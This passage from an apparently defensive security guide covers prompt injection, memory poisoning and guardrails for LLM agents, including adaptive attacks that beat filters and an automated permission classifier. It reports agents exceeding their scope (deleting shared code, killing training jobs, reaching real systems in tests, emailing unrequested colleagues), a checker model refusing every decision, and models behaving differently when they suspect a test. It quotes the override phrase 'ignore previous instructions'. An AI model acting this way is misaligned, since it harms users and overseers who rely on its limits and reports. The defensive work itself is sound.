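With no defence and no attacker, the models completed 89% to 100% of requests correctly without involving the user. Enforcement lowered this rate to 86% for every model. In this test, 15 of every 105 requests were the first to need a particular fact from an outside document, and each of those required one exchange with the user. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of different outside facts an agent relies on, and using the same fact again requires no further exchange.

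The cautious models interrupted the user more often when the software showed labels without enforcing them than when it enforced them. The software sometimes merged the user's answer with an untrusted note on the same subject and labelled the result untrusted, so the model asked again. More than half of Gemini's exchanges with the user were about details the user had already given. Enforcement solved the problem by keeping trusted and untrusted entries apart.

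Llama's remaining 5% attack success rate came entirely from false details that the simulated user approved. This user accepted one false detail in ten, and when that rose to one in two, the attack success rate reached 15%. Real users might do worse, since a person who is asked for a supplier's account number may look it up in the attacker's email. The planted texts were also simple and did not adapt to the defence.

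*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) reports a result that looks stronger. It tests a system that fixes each memory's authority according to its origin when the agent first saves it. The system blocked all 1,152 attacks, while 38.2% succeeded without it, and the agent completed just as many legitimate tasks. Motwani explains that the system also asks users to confirm actions based on uncorroborated outside information. The two results are compatible because the agent can complete a task and still interrupt the user.

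Labels on content have to carry over to any notes the agent writes about that content. Motwani tried an expiry rule that covered only word-for-word tool output, and it made no difference to any model, because the model's own notes about what it had read persisted.

### False facts that contain no instruction

Enforced labels protect actions such as payments, but a false memory can still make an agent's answers wrong. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added plainly worded false statements to an agent's memory, for example that a user had 15 playlists when the true number was 20. These made up 1.2% of the stored text, yet the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. A screening system that caught 83% of indirect injections in another test rejected none of the 360 false memories. They contained no suspicious wording, and the screener had no way to check how many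 playlists the user had.

Karunanidhi then tried ranking memories partly by source. Aegis, the memory product under test, scored each memory on its similarity to the question and on the trust level assigned to its source. At the default setting, higher trust could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175. Attackers gained 0.32 in similarity by wording their statements like the expected question, so the defence had no measurable effect.

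Raising the weight on trust restored accuracy to 70% in a test where most untrusted memories were harmless. But an untrusted memory then needed a similarity lead of about 0.54, on a scale of 0 to 1, to outrank a trusted one. When the correct answers came from untrusted sources, none of them were retrieved and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests instead reserving a limited number of places in the search results by source, but has not built this.

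### Expiry and rollback

An expiry date limits how long a planted memory can remain stored before a suitable task comes up. In Motwani's test, expiring untrusted memories after 20 sessions also removed legitimate facts. For the three models that had previously lost no details, 1% to 4% of requests then needed a missing detail. The expiry period should start when the original text arrives. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which later memory updates renew the injected text, so a period that restarted with each update might never end.

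Operators who discover a malicious document need to remove everything the agent learned from it. When Motwani withdrew the planted documents after each run, 67% to 93% of the saved items, depending on the model, stayed in memory if the notes had no labels, and none stayed if they did. Motwani did not measure how many legitimate memories were also deleted. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents asked to clean up their own memory both removed the malicious content and kept the required legitimate memories in only 56.1% of poisoned cases.

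Operators can also restore a complete copy of the memory from before the attack. This works without labels, but it discards everything legitimate the agent has learned since, and Lin and colleagues note that it may bring back information a user had asked to delete. The operator also has to restore the procedures the agent has written for itself. In one study they discuss, deleting harmful procedures recovered little of the lost performance because the agent had already built new ones from them. Deleting the new ones as well recovered more.

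Restoring the memory doesn't undo payments or messages the agent has already sent. To find those, operators need a log of which memories the agent used for each action, stored where the agent cannot change it.

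## Filters, fixed rules and human approval as guardrails

Operators also try to stop harmful actions before they happen, usually with some mix of classifiers, fixed rules and human approval.

### How each kind decides

A classifier is a model that estimates how likely a piece of text or a proposed action is to be harmful. Software blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Some classifiers check material such as web pages before it reaches the agent, while others check the agent's answers or the tool calls it proposes.

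A fixed rule always blocks a certain action, such as emailing anyone outside the company. Ordinary software checks each request against the rule, so persuasive wording makes no difference.

With human approval, the agent waits while someone reads a description of the action and allows or refuses it. That person may know things no rule covers, for instance that a supplier closed last month.

A security boundary blocks access through a mechanism the attacker does not control. Fixed rules can meet that standard if software outside the model enforces them and they cover every route to the action. Classifiers cannot meet it because their output depends on text the attacker may have written. Human approval meets it only partly, because software can guarantee that nothing happens until a person approves, but that person's decision depends on how closely they are paying attention and on what the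 approval request shows.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) measured the effect of security settings in six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All six ran the same model, GLM-5.2, on coding tasks with hostile material planted in files, tools and other resources.

| Setting switched on | Attack success, off → on | Effect on task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | Fell by 24.5 percentage points |
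| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | Fell by 34.0 percentage points |
| Auto-approve, which skips confirmations | 29.2% → 95.6% | Rose |

The starting rates differ, so the table shows what each setting changed but does not rank the settings. The last row compares software settings, so it does not measure how carefully people read prompts.

Lists of permitted or forbidden commands also reduced attacks with little loss of usefulness, but they left gaps, because a hijacked agent can often do the same thing another way. David C similarly warns against relying on filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can rephrase them in endless ways. A rule is much stronger if it blocks the effect of an attack, for example by making a folder read-only.

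Reviewers also need to check that a rule is switched on. Zhu and colleagues looked at 40 coding agents and found that about half of the security features they could confirm were off by default.

### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend having filters, fixed rules and human approval in place at deployment. They advise operators to give an agent narrow objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules, and to back these with deny lists and limits in the APIs it calls, because an injection can override a rule that exists only in the agent's instructions. The agencies also recommend filters that range from simple rules to machine-learning detectors, and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before work starts.

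Designers or operators should decide which actions need a person's approval. If the agent decided, an attacker who had hijacked it could make it treat a harmful action as routine. The agencies list system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions that need approval. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which could have stopped the insider who asked an update agent to clean up the firewall logs.

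The agencies ask for several overlapping layers so that no single failure compromises the whole system. How much a second layer helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks pass both. But if developers trained the filters on similar examples, an attack that gets past one will often get past the other, and the combined miss rate could be close to 10%. A filter and a network rule are much less likely to fail together, because wording that gets past the filter doesn't help an attack get through a blocked connection.

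### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers of filters and similar defences have often reported attack success rates near zero. Earlier tests mostly used fixed collections of known attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of these defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which users try to get prohibited content out of a model.

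Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who has plenty of computing power and keeps revising the attack. Their automated attacks generated a batch of candidate texts, scored how close each came to working, and used the best ones to generate the next batch. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

| Defence | How it works | Result with earlier tests | Result with adaptive attacks |
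|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat trusted text so the model keeps to the user's task | Attack success as low as 1% | Attack success above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% attack success | 96% attack success |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Almost no missed attacks | Bypassed in every case |

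The study also tested four filters that scan text for injections. Attacks succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and over 90% of the time against the other three, including Google's Model Armor. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office instructions, such as a company policy that required an extra step. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either.

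The automated attack on the filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't see. It could also make many attempts, so these rates do not predict how often a single hostile email would work. But the competitors beat every challenge with only limited feedback. In the scenarios where the researchers compared the two, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the competitors together succeeded in all of them.

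Newer models would probably do better against the same texts, but Opus 5's results against the better-trained version of Shade show that a stronger attacker can still make a large difference. All 12 defences depend at some point on how a model responds to the attacker's text, so the study is not evidence against limits such as a blocked network connection.

In 2023, Wiz advised developers to treat prompt and response filters as weak security boundaries until the filters had proved effective at protecting customers from one another. It recommended using filters alongside stronger boundaries, such as a separate index for each customer, and never in place of them. In an isolation review, installing a filter therefore does not remove anything from the list of what an attacker could reach.

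### What people approve

According to Anthropic's May 2026 post, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August the rate had reached 97%. The rate measures how often people approve, not how often they are wrong. Most commands are harmless, so a very careful reviewer might also approve 93% of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding exercise and replaced one of the permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% among those who saw the command early in a session to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers may take more care with their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing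 for an automated alternative. Still, the drop over a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

People did better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

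The group with standing rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions, about 40%, compared with about 60% for the group that decided on each action individually. The standing-rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when prompted. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. An operator who wants a rule to protect people from a bad decision when prompted therefore has to choose "never" for at least some actions.

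The 60% is much higher than the 13.6% among Anthropic's testers, probably partly because more than a third of Yan's actions were unwanted and the day was short. Anthropic's test is closer to a developer's work, where a developer may see hundreds of harmless prompts before a dangerous one.

Approval prompts can also leave out what people need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

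An approval prompt that accurately describes one action may not show what a series of actions will do. An agent might ask to copy a customer list into a folder, and later ask to share that folder with a contractor. Each request could be reasonable on its own, but together they give the contractor the customer list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that approval screens restate what the user wanted, identify the exact action, and describe its combined effect with earlier actions.

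Permission prompts fell by 84% with Anthropic's sandbox, but this figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts may still help people read the remaining ones more carefully.

### An automated reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with classifiers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. A probe scans what each tool returns. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack Claude, the probe adds a warning before Claude reads it.
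2. When Claude proposes an action, the software allows file reads and edits inside the project without further checks.
3. For most other actions, a classifier makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking.
4. If the classifier objects, it considers the action again with more reasoning and makes a final decision.
5. Claude looks for a safer way to do anything the classifier blocks. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

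The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the text that tools return. Instructions injected into a web page therefore don't reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked Claude can't use its explanations to persuade the classifier to allow a harmful call.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
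| 52 overeager actions from real sessions | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data | Missed 5.7% |
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |

Anthropic's statement that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions comes from the first row. In an overeager action, Claude tries to help but goes further than the user allowed. For example, when a user asked it to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a project's code), it tried to delete copies on a shared server.

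The 83% is the detection rate for Claude's own excesses, not for injections. An attacker would choose an action and a justification likely to pass. With only 52 test cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user.

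Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a more adversarial test by inserting artificial attacks into coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. No injection succeeded against auto mode in the Trajectory Labs test, but weeks later Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that Johann Rehberger had got past auto mode in most runs. Willison agreed with Rehberger that agents facing possible attack need a sandbox and restricted network access.

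*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much higher miss rates. Claude Code's automated checker approved 54% of the proposed actions that were outside the scope of the agent's task, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. But many of the requests were ambiguous. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark permitted deleting only the user's own files, and the checker let the agent delete a colleague's.

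Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent's tools had returned. A human reviewer with the same information could only have guessed. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked less legitimate work. In 384 new runs with the rules stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

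Replacing the checker with a stronger model was less useful. With Claude Opus 5.5 as its checker, Claude Code missed one of 24 out-of-scope actions, down from ten, but wrongful blocks on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134. Opus 5.5 refused to answer every time Claude Code asked it for a final decision, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

### When the user's own request is the attack

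Auto mode's classifier depends on the user's messages showing what the user wants. They don't in cases like the February 2026 phishing exercise at Anthropic, in which Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

An intent-based check compares what the user asked for with what the agent is about to do. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the agent starts uploading a password file, the mismatch is obvious. In the exercise there was no mismatch, because the employee had pasted in the attacker's prompt. Hiding tool results from the classifier would not have helped, because the hostile text was in the user's message, which the classifier treats as trusted input, and an approval prompt would have gone to the employee the attacker had just fooled.

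Anthropic has since added "hard denies" to auto mode. These are categories of action, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, that the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. That makes the user's intent irrelevant, which is the right response to this attack. But a model still has to detect that encoded text contains secrets, whereas a network rule that blocks the destination works regardless of what the text contains.

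The prompt nearly caused a second problem when staff posted it in Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it, because some of the company's agents read Slack. After somebody pointed this out, the team added a distinctive string of characters to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### What guardrails add to a boundary

Guardrails reduce how often attacks reach the outer boundary. Suppose hijacked agents at a company try to send data out 20 times a year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of finding a gap in the network rules. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If a filter stops 18 of the 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 4%. The benefit is smaller against an attacker who keeps revising an attack until it passes the filter, as Shade usually did against Anthropic's probes.

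Filters can also raise an alarm. If a filter blocks attacks without alerting anyone, attackers can keep practising. Catching an attack early matters because it may not be apparent from the logs later. Anthropic's engineers point out that when a hijacked agent sends data through a permitted route, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

Alerts are useful only if staff have time to read them. The first stage of auto mode's classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary tool calls, and the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. If a company's agents made 10,000 such calls a day, the first stage alone would raise 850 false alarms and the full process would raise 40. The Five Eyes agencies advise operators to prioritize reviewing cases where a guardrail fired or a person refused an action.

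Guardrails can catch harmful actions that an agent's permissions allow. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped both. A filter might also catch a fraudulent link in a Slack message to Alice that Progent's rules would allow.

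A guardrail may be the only protection against this kind of harm, so its miss rate matters more than it would with a firm boundary behind it. Operators can rely on it less by making actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days. Where that is impossible, a person should check the most serious actions. Anthropic recommends this for high-stakes changes to production systems, even with auto mode on.

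## A worked review, testing and the decision to release

In this invented example of how the controls work together, an online shop wants an assistant to handle its support email. The assistant would read customers' messages, query 200,000 order records (one per customer), issue refunds and send replies. The reviewers work out what a hijacked model could do under two designs.

### A support assistant under two designs

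In the design that is quickest to build, the assistant uses a shared account with access to every record and to the payment system, and its server can connect to anything on the internet. The narrower design puts ordinary software around the model:

1. The software works out which customer sent the email and opens a session for that customer.
2. The model gets a tool that reads the customer's record. The tool has no field for a customer number, so the model can't ask for anyone else's.
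3. If the model proposes a refund, the software checks that the order belongs to this customer and that the customer's refunds for the month stay within £50. The money goes back to the card that paid.
4. If the model writes a reply, the software fills in the sender's address and removes links and images.
5. The server can connect only to these tools and to the model provider's API. The API connection needs the kind of account check that Anthropic added to Cowork, so that an attacker's key can't turn it into a way out.

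This roughly follows the privilege-drop rule, because the model can do little that the email's author could not ask for in person.

| | Shared account, open network | Narrowed access |
|---|---|---|
| Records within reach | 200,000 | 1 |
| Refunds | Any amount on any order | £50 |
| Places to send data | Any email address or website | The sender's address |
| Worst outcome of ten successful attacks | All 200,000 records stolen, and refunds on every order | Ten records disclosed and £500 refunded |

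Suppose 10,000 hostile emails arrive each year and 0.1% of them succeed, for an expected ten successes. Under the shared design, the first success can expose all 200,000 records, so the other nine add little damage. If the shop kept that design and relied on a better model, the success rate would have to fall to 0.001% to bring the expected number down to one per decade. Narrowing the access cuts the worst disclosure to ten records with the same model.

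### If the success rate is higher

The 0.1% is an assumption and may be too low. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The entrants had an advantage over a stranger emailing a shop, because they could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. Newer models also resist these attacks better. But the success rate against a shop that uses a cheaper model could easily be within that range.

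At 8.5%, 850 attacks a year would succeed. The narrow design would lose up to £42,500 in refunds, and the shared design would lose the same 200,000 records as before. The shop could also limit the assistant's total refunds to £1,000 a day. This would stop a burst of attacks, but not attacks spread over the year, which would take only about £116 a day. To catch those, staff would have to compare refunds with the goods customers returned.

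Staff reading the assistant's replies probably wouldn't notice the attacks. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model's final answer also gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the model marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the user's summary.

### What the narrow design leaves open

The narrow design depends on knowing who sent each email, and senders can forge addresses. If an attacker forges a customer's address, the software opens that customer's record. The reply goes to the real customer, so the attacker learns nothing, provided the software ignores any separate reply address in the message. A refund would go to the customer's card, so the shop would lose money but the attacker would gain nothing.

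An attacker could do more harm through the reply itself, by forging a victim's address and getting the assistant to write a fraudulent message, which the shop would then send to the victim from its own address. Removing links helps, but a false telephone number would still get through. The shop should therefore run the standard checks on the sending domain and reject any email that fails before the model reads it. Those checks don't help if the attacker has broken into the customer's mailbox, so the assistant should direct anyone who asks to use a new delivery address or payment card to log in on the website.

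Dishonest customers can also use injection to get a £50 refund they aren't owed. The shop already has to budget for customers who try lying to a human clerk for the same purpose. Records may contain text from other people, such as a gift message, so even an honest customer's session may include hostile instructions.

### MATRA's scores for an OpenClaw assistant

The shop has few enough routes to compare by hand. For systems with dozens, *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scoring method and applies it to OpenClaw, the open-source agent platform. In the paper's scenario, a developer runs an online booking service and lets OpenClaw answer customers' emails. The agent can also run shell commands and query the live database, and the developer instructs it through the messaging app Telegram.

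The method has four stages:

1. Reviewers draw a diagram of how data moves through the system and list the assets that need protection.
2. The people responsible for the business rate how bad it would be to lose each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The ratings are low, moderate and high.
3. For each serious outcome, reviewers draw an attack tree. It divides the outcome into objectives that must all succeed, then lists the routes to each objective in this particular system.
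4. Reviewers rate each route's likelihood, considering the attacker's skill and the existing controls, and combine the ratings into a risk score.

An attacker can choose the easiest route to each objective but has to achieve all of them. The likelihood of the outcome is therefore

min over objectives (max over routes)

The risk score is this likelihood multiplied by the impact, with low, moderate and high counted as 1, 2 and 3. The highest possible score is 9.

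| Outcome | Cause | Score with default settings | Score with added controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customers' data | A malicious customer's email | 9 | 9 with a container sandbox; 3 with limits on email recipients and cleaned-up output |
| Booking service overloaded | A competitor's text on a web page | 9 | 3 with limits on database queries |
| Booking records corrupted | The model's own mistake | 6 | 3 with a read-only database account |

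The sandbox was a Docker container with no network connection, so the agent could not send out data with a shell command such as curl, which makes web requests. But OpenClaw's messaging tool runs on the host, outside the container, so a hijacked agent could still email the data. It could also put customers' details in the address of an image in a Telegram message, and the developer's app would fetch that address automatically. The likelihood of theft and the score both stayed high because these two easy routes were still open.

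The sandbox was useful even though the score stayed at 9. It closed one route, which matters once the others are closed too, but a score based on the easiest route doesn't reflect partial progress. Van hamme and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to look at all feasible routes, not just the easiest.

The fall to 3 is more doubtful, because it depends on which recipients the allowlist permits. The attacker in this scenario is a customer, and a support agent has to answer customers. If the allowlist includes all customers, a hijacked agent can put other people's records in its reply to the attacker. The shop's design avoids this problem because the model can't read those records.

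The corruption scenario can happen without an attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent leaves the word "unpaid" out of its database command, so it cancels paid bookings too. A read-only account would prevent the mistake, but then the agent couldn't cancel any bookings. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having a person confirm each change before the database makes it permanent.

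The ratings come from expert judgement, and the scales are deliberately coarse. If the impact is high, no control can bring the score below 3. The scores are useful for deciding which route to close next, but the shop would still have to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

### Testing boundaries without the model

A review on paper examines the isolation boundaries only as someone has described them. Reading the code helps, but testers still have to try the attack paths they find. *AgentXploit* (2026), which describes a system for auditing agents before deployment, notes that access to the code reveals possible attack paths without establishing that they work.

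Fokou (2026), in *Parallax*, recommends testing the defences without the model. In this method, which Fokou calls Assume-Compromise Evaluation, a test program replaces the model and sends forbidden tool calls directly to the software that should block them. Fokou had first tried the attacks through three language models, but all three refused every harmful request whether the defences were on or off, so even a system with no boundary would have had perfect results.

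The direct tests exposed gaps in the rules, which did not cover files holding credentials, a system file listing user accounts, or the agent's own configuration. After Fokou closed these gaps and added 17 patterns for recognising shell attacks, the system blocked 277 of 280 forbidden calls and none of the 50 legitimate ones. A stricter setting blocked all 280 forbidden calls but also blocked 18 of the legitimate ones.

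Those figures come from attacks that Fokou had already used to improve the system, so new attacks may succeed more often. Fixed policy rules stopped only 43 of the blocked calls. Most of the other blocked calls depended on a stage that combines patterns with a classifier, or on a second language model. The second model had classified all three calls that got through as harmless. One of them was a web request to a plausible-looking address.

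For the shop, a set of direct tests might look like this:

| Boundary | Forbidden attempts | Where to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Fetch another customer's record by its number; search for a common surname; export the table | The data returned |
| Refunds | Refund £50.01; refund £30 twice; refund someone else's order; send 20 requests at once | The payment provider's test account |
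| Replies | Add a second recipient; insert an image | Test mailboxes |
| Network | Contact an outside server by name, by numerical address and through a DNS lookup | That server's log |
| Logs and keys | Delete a log entry; read the payment key; use a cancelled token | The log store and the services concerned |

The 20 simultaneous requests test for a common programming error. If the software checks each £50 refund against the limit before it has recorded any of the others, all 20 pass and the customer gets £1,000.

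Testers should make these attempts from where the agent's code will run, using the agent's credentials. They should pair each with a permitted request, such as a £49 refund. Otherwise a tool that refuses everything because of a bug will look secure, as happened in Jing's tests of separated roles. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a public catalogue of testable security requirements, can help reviewers find boundaries they have forgotten.

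Direct tests can miss routes that nobody thought to list. They are also poor at finding harm from permitted calls, such as a reply with a false telephone number. If testers use a copy of the system, its settings may differ from the live one's.

### Test environments that were online by mistake

Even security specialists can be wrong about whether a system is connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests run in an environment built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In six runs, models got into the real systems of three organisations.

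The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but neither company knew of the error until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in late July. Anthropic says that checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also reached the internet from an Irregular environment that was meant to be isolated, again because of a configuration error.

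According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, someone watching 1,000 runs would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing an incident (1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%). A tester who tried to open an outside website from inside the environment would probably have found the connection at once. Irregular now wants to recheck its evaluations before each run because environments change. In this case, the invented name of a target company matched a real web domain.

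The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem that summer. According to its *Incident Report*, staff had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents used it to act against real people and organisations. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. A connection test would have found nothing wrong, because the system was working as intended. AISI now requires a reason for internet access each time and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run.

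None of these incidents began with prompt injection, but an attacker who hijacked an agent could exploit the same open connection.

### Injection tests on the whole system

Once the boundaries pass, testers can put the model back and send hostile emails through the complete system. They should record separately whether the model followed the injected instruction and whether any harm resulted.

Mikhalev (2026) shows in *Prompt Injection Evals* why both results matter. Mikhalev gave six small open-weight models the same office tasks in a system with no route to the internet. Each model acted on hidden instructions in zero to six of 12 attempts. No data left the company with any model, because the software that ran the tools blocked every email to an outside address.

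A company might decide to release any model that resists 90% of injections and completes 75% of ordinary tasks. That rule would have approved MiniCPM, which followed a hidden instruction only once but tried to email a quarterly report to an outsider as a result. A boundary kept the report inside, but the rule doesn't take that boundary into account. The rule would also have rejected the only model that never followed a hidden instruction, because it completed only 13 of 18 ordinary tasks.

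The boundary did not prevent all harm. IBM's Granite model sent 17 emails to colleagues whom nobody had asked it to contact, and a payroll file sent to the wrong colleague can be a serious breach. Testers who checked only the outgoing connections would have missed these emails. Mikhalev tested a system he designed himself on 15 tasks, so the results are better evidence for recording both outcomes than for the strength of the system.

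Tests of the whole system also miss things, because many use simulated tools for safety. *CART* (2026), for instance, describes a testing system whose tools record what the agent tries to do and return fixed answers, without touching a real network or mailbox. Such a test can show that an agent tried to issue a £5,000 refund, but not whether the payment software would have blocked it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that an environment simulated by a language model cannot reproduce every outside effect. It recommends reporting the model and software versions, the permissions and the exact trust boundary alongside the results. Without those details, the shop couldn't tell whether last year's test still applied.

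A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Anthropic put two newer models through a simulated version of a scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions. The newer models took such actions substantially less often, and whenever they did, they had first stated that the environment was simulated. Because the environment was in fact simulated, Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

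Good results in these tests should never make up for a failed boundary test. If the refund software accepts £50.01, the shop should fix it before launch, even if the model has resisted every hostile email so far.

### What the isolation costs

The main drawback of the narrow design is that the assistant can't handle some emails. Someone who received a gift may ask about an order in another person's name, and some customers write from an address the shop doesn't recognise. Refunds above £50 also go to staff. If the shop receives 60,000 genuine emails a year and 3% of them need a person for these reasons, at five minutes each, staff spend 150 hours a year on them. That is a small burden compared with the theft of 200,000 records, but the advantage might be smaller for a business with more unusual requests.

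Extra checks can also slow an agent down. In Fokou's tests, a fixed rule took less than a millisecond, while the classifier and the second language model each typically took about two seconds. A customer waiting for an email won't notice two seconds, but a programmer whose agent makes 200 tool calls in an hour would lose nearly seven minutes if every call went through one of the slow checks. This is a good reason to write fixed rules for the most common actions.

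Isolation can hide an agent from the company's own defenders. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on staff computers to monitor running programs for signs of an attack. Anthropic says this software shows Claude Cowork's virtual machine as a single opaque process. If injected code started searching the files in a shared folder, the security team would see that Cowork was running but not what was happening inside the virtual machine.

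Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. An investigator could use the logs to reconstruct a theft only after it had happened. Companies can recover some visibility by monitoring what leaves the virtual machine, such as network traffic and changes to shared folders. They could also install monitoring software inside it, though an attacker who took full control of the machine might switch that off. Companies whose rules require live monitoring of every computer need to settle this before they adopt such a product, and Anthropic advises developers of similar systems to expect the question early.

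The shop has less of a problem because its assistant has to use the shop's own software for every record, refund and reply. That software can log each request as it happens, and the model can't access that log.

### Deciding whether to release

The decision starts from the worst things that could still happen. For the shop, the reviewers might write: "A hijacked assistant could send false statements from our address, show a customer's record to anyone who controls that customer's mailbox, and refund up to £50 per customer per month and £1,000 a day in total." A manager can accept or reject that statement without knowing how a language model works. The same statement for the shared design would begin with the loss of every customer's record, and the shop should not release that design.

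A named person has to accept the remaining risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that an organisation's policies define who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. In the shop, the owner might be the head of customer service, whose budget would cover the refunds and who could switch the assistant off. The developer who built the assistant is a poor choice for sole owner because they have the most to gain from a launch.

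The shop can then widen the assistant's access in phases:

| Phase | What the assistant may do | What the shop needs to see before going further |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft replies for staff to send | Staff rarely have to correct a draft; all the reply tests pass |
| 2 | Send replies, while staff issue refunds | No replies to the wrong person; sender checks work on real email |
| 3 | Refund up to £10 | Refunds match returned goods; all the refund tests pass |
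| 4 | Refund up to £50 | The owner approves the higher limit |

The refund tests have to pass before the third phase begins, however quiet the second has been.

The software that runs the tools should write its logs to a separate store that cannot be altered with the assistant's credentials. Each entry should link the action to the email that prompted it, because that link may be the only evidence that an attacker obtained a refund.

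The owner must also be able to cut the assistant off without disabling anything else. Cowork gives each virtual machine its own limited token, which Anthropic can revoke without cancelling the user's. The shop's assistant also needs credentials that it doesn't share with the website or with staff. Before launch, the shop should revoke them during a test and time how long the refunds take to stop, because an attacker could keep issuing refunds up to the daily limit until then.

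The agencies recommend rehearsing the response to a compromised agent and keeping an earlier version of the agent to return to. They also suggest restricting permissions automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly. For example, the assistant could lose permission to issue refunds whenever it reaches the daily limit, until a person restores that permission. An attacker could trigger this to delay genuine refunds, so the shop would need staff ready to handle the queue.

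Finally, the approval should list the events that require another review, to guard against isolation drift. For the shop, these would include:

- a new tool, credential or source of text
- a higher refund limit, or a new kind of recipient for replies
- another system that starts to act on the assistant's output
- a failed boundary test, or a refund that nobody can explain
- a new model, if the shop granted any access because earlier models seemed unlikely to misuse it

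The approval should also expire on a fixed date, perhaps after six months. AISI's decision to allow internet access became unsafe without any change to the access itself, so a list of changes to the system might not have prompted anyone to reconsider the decision.
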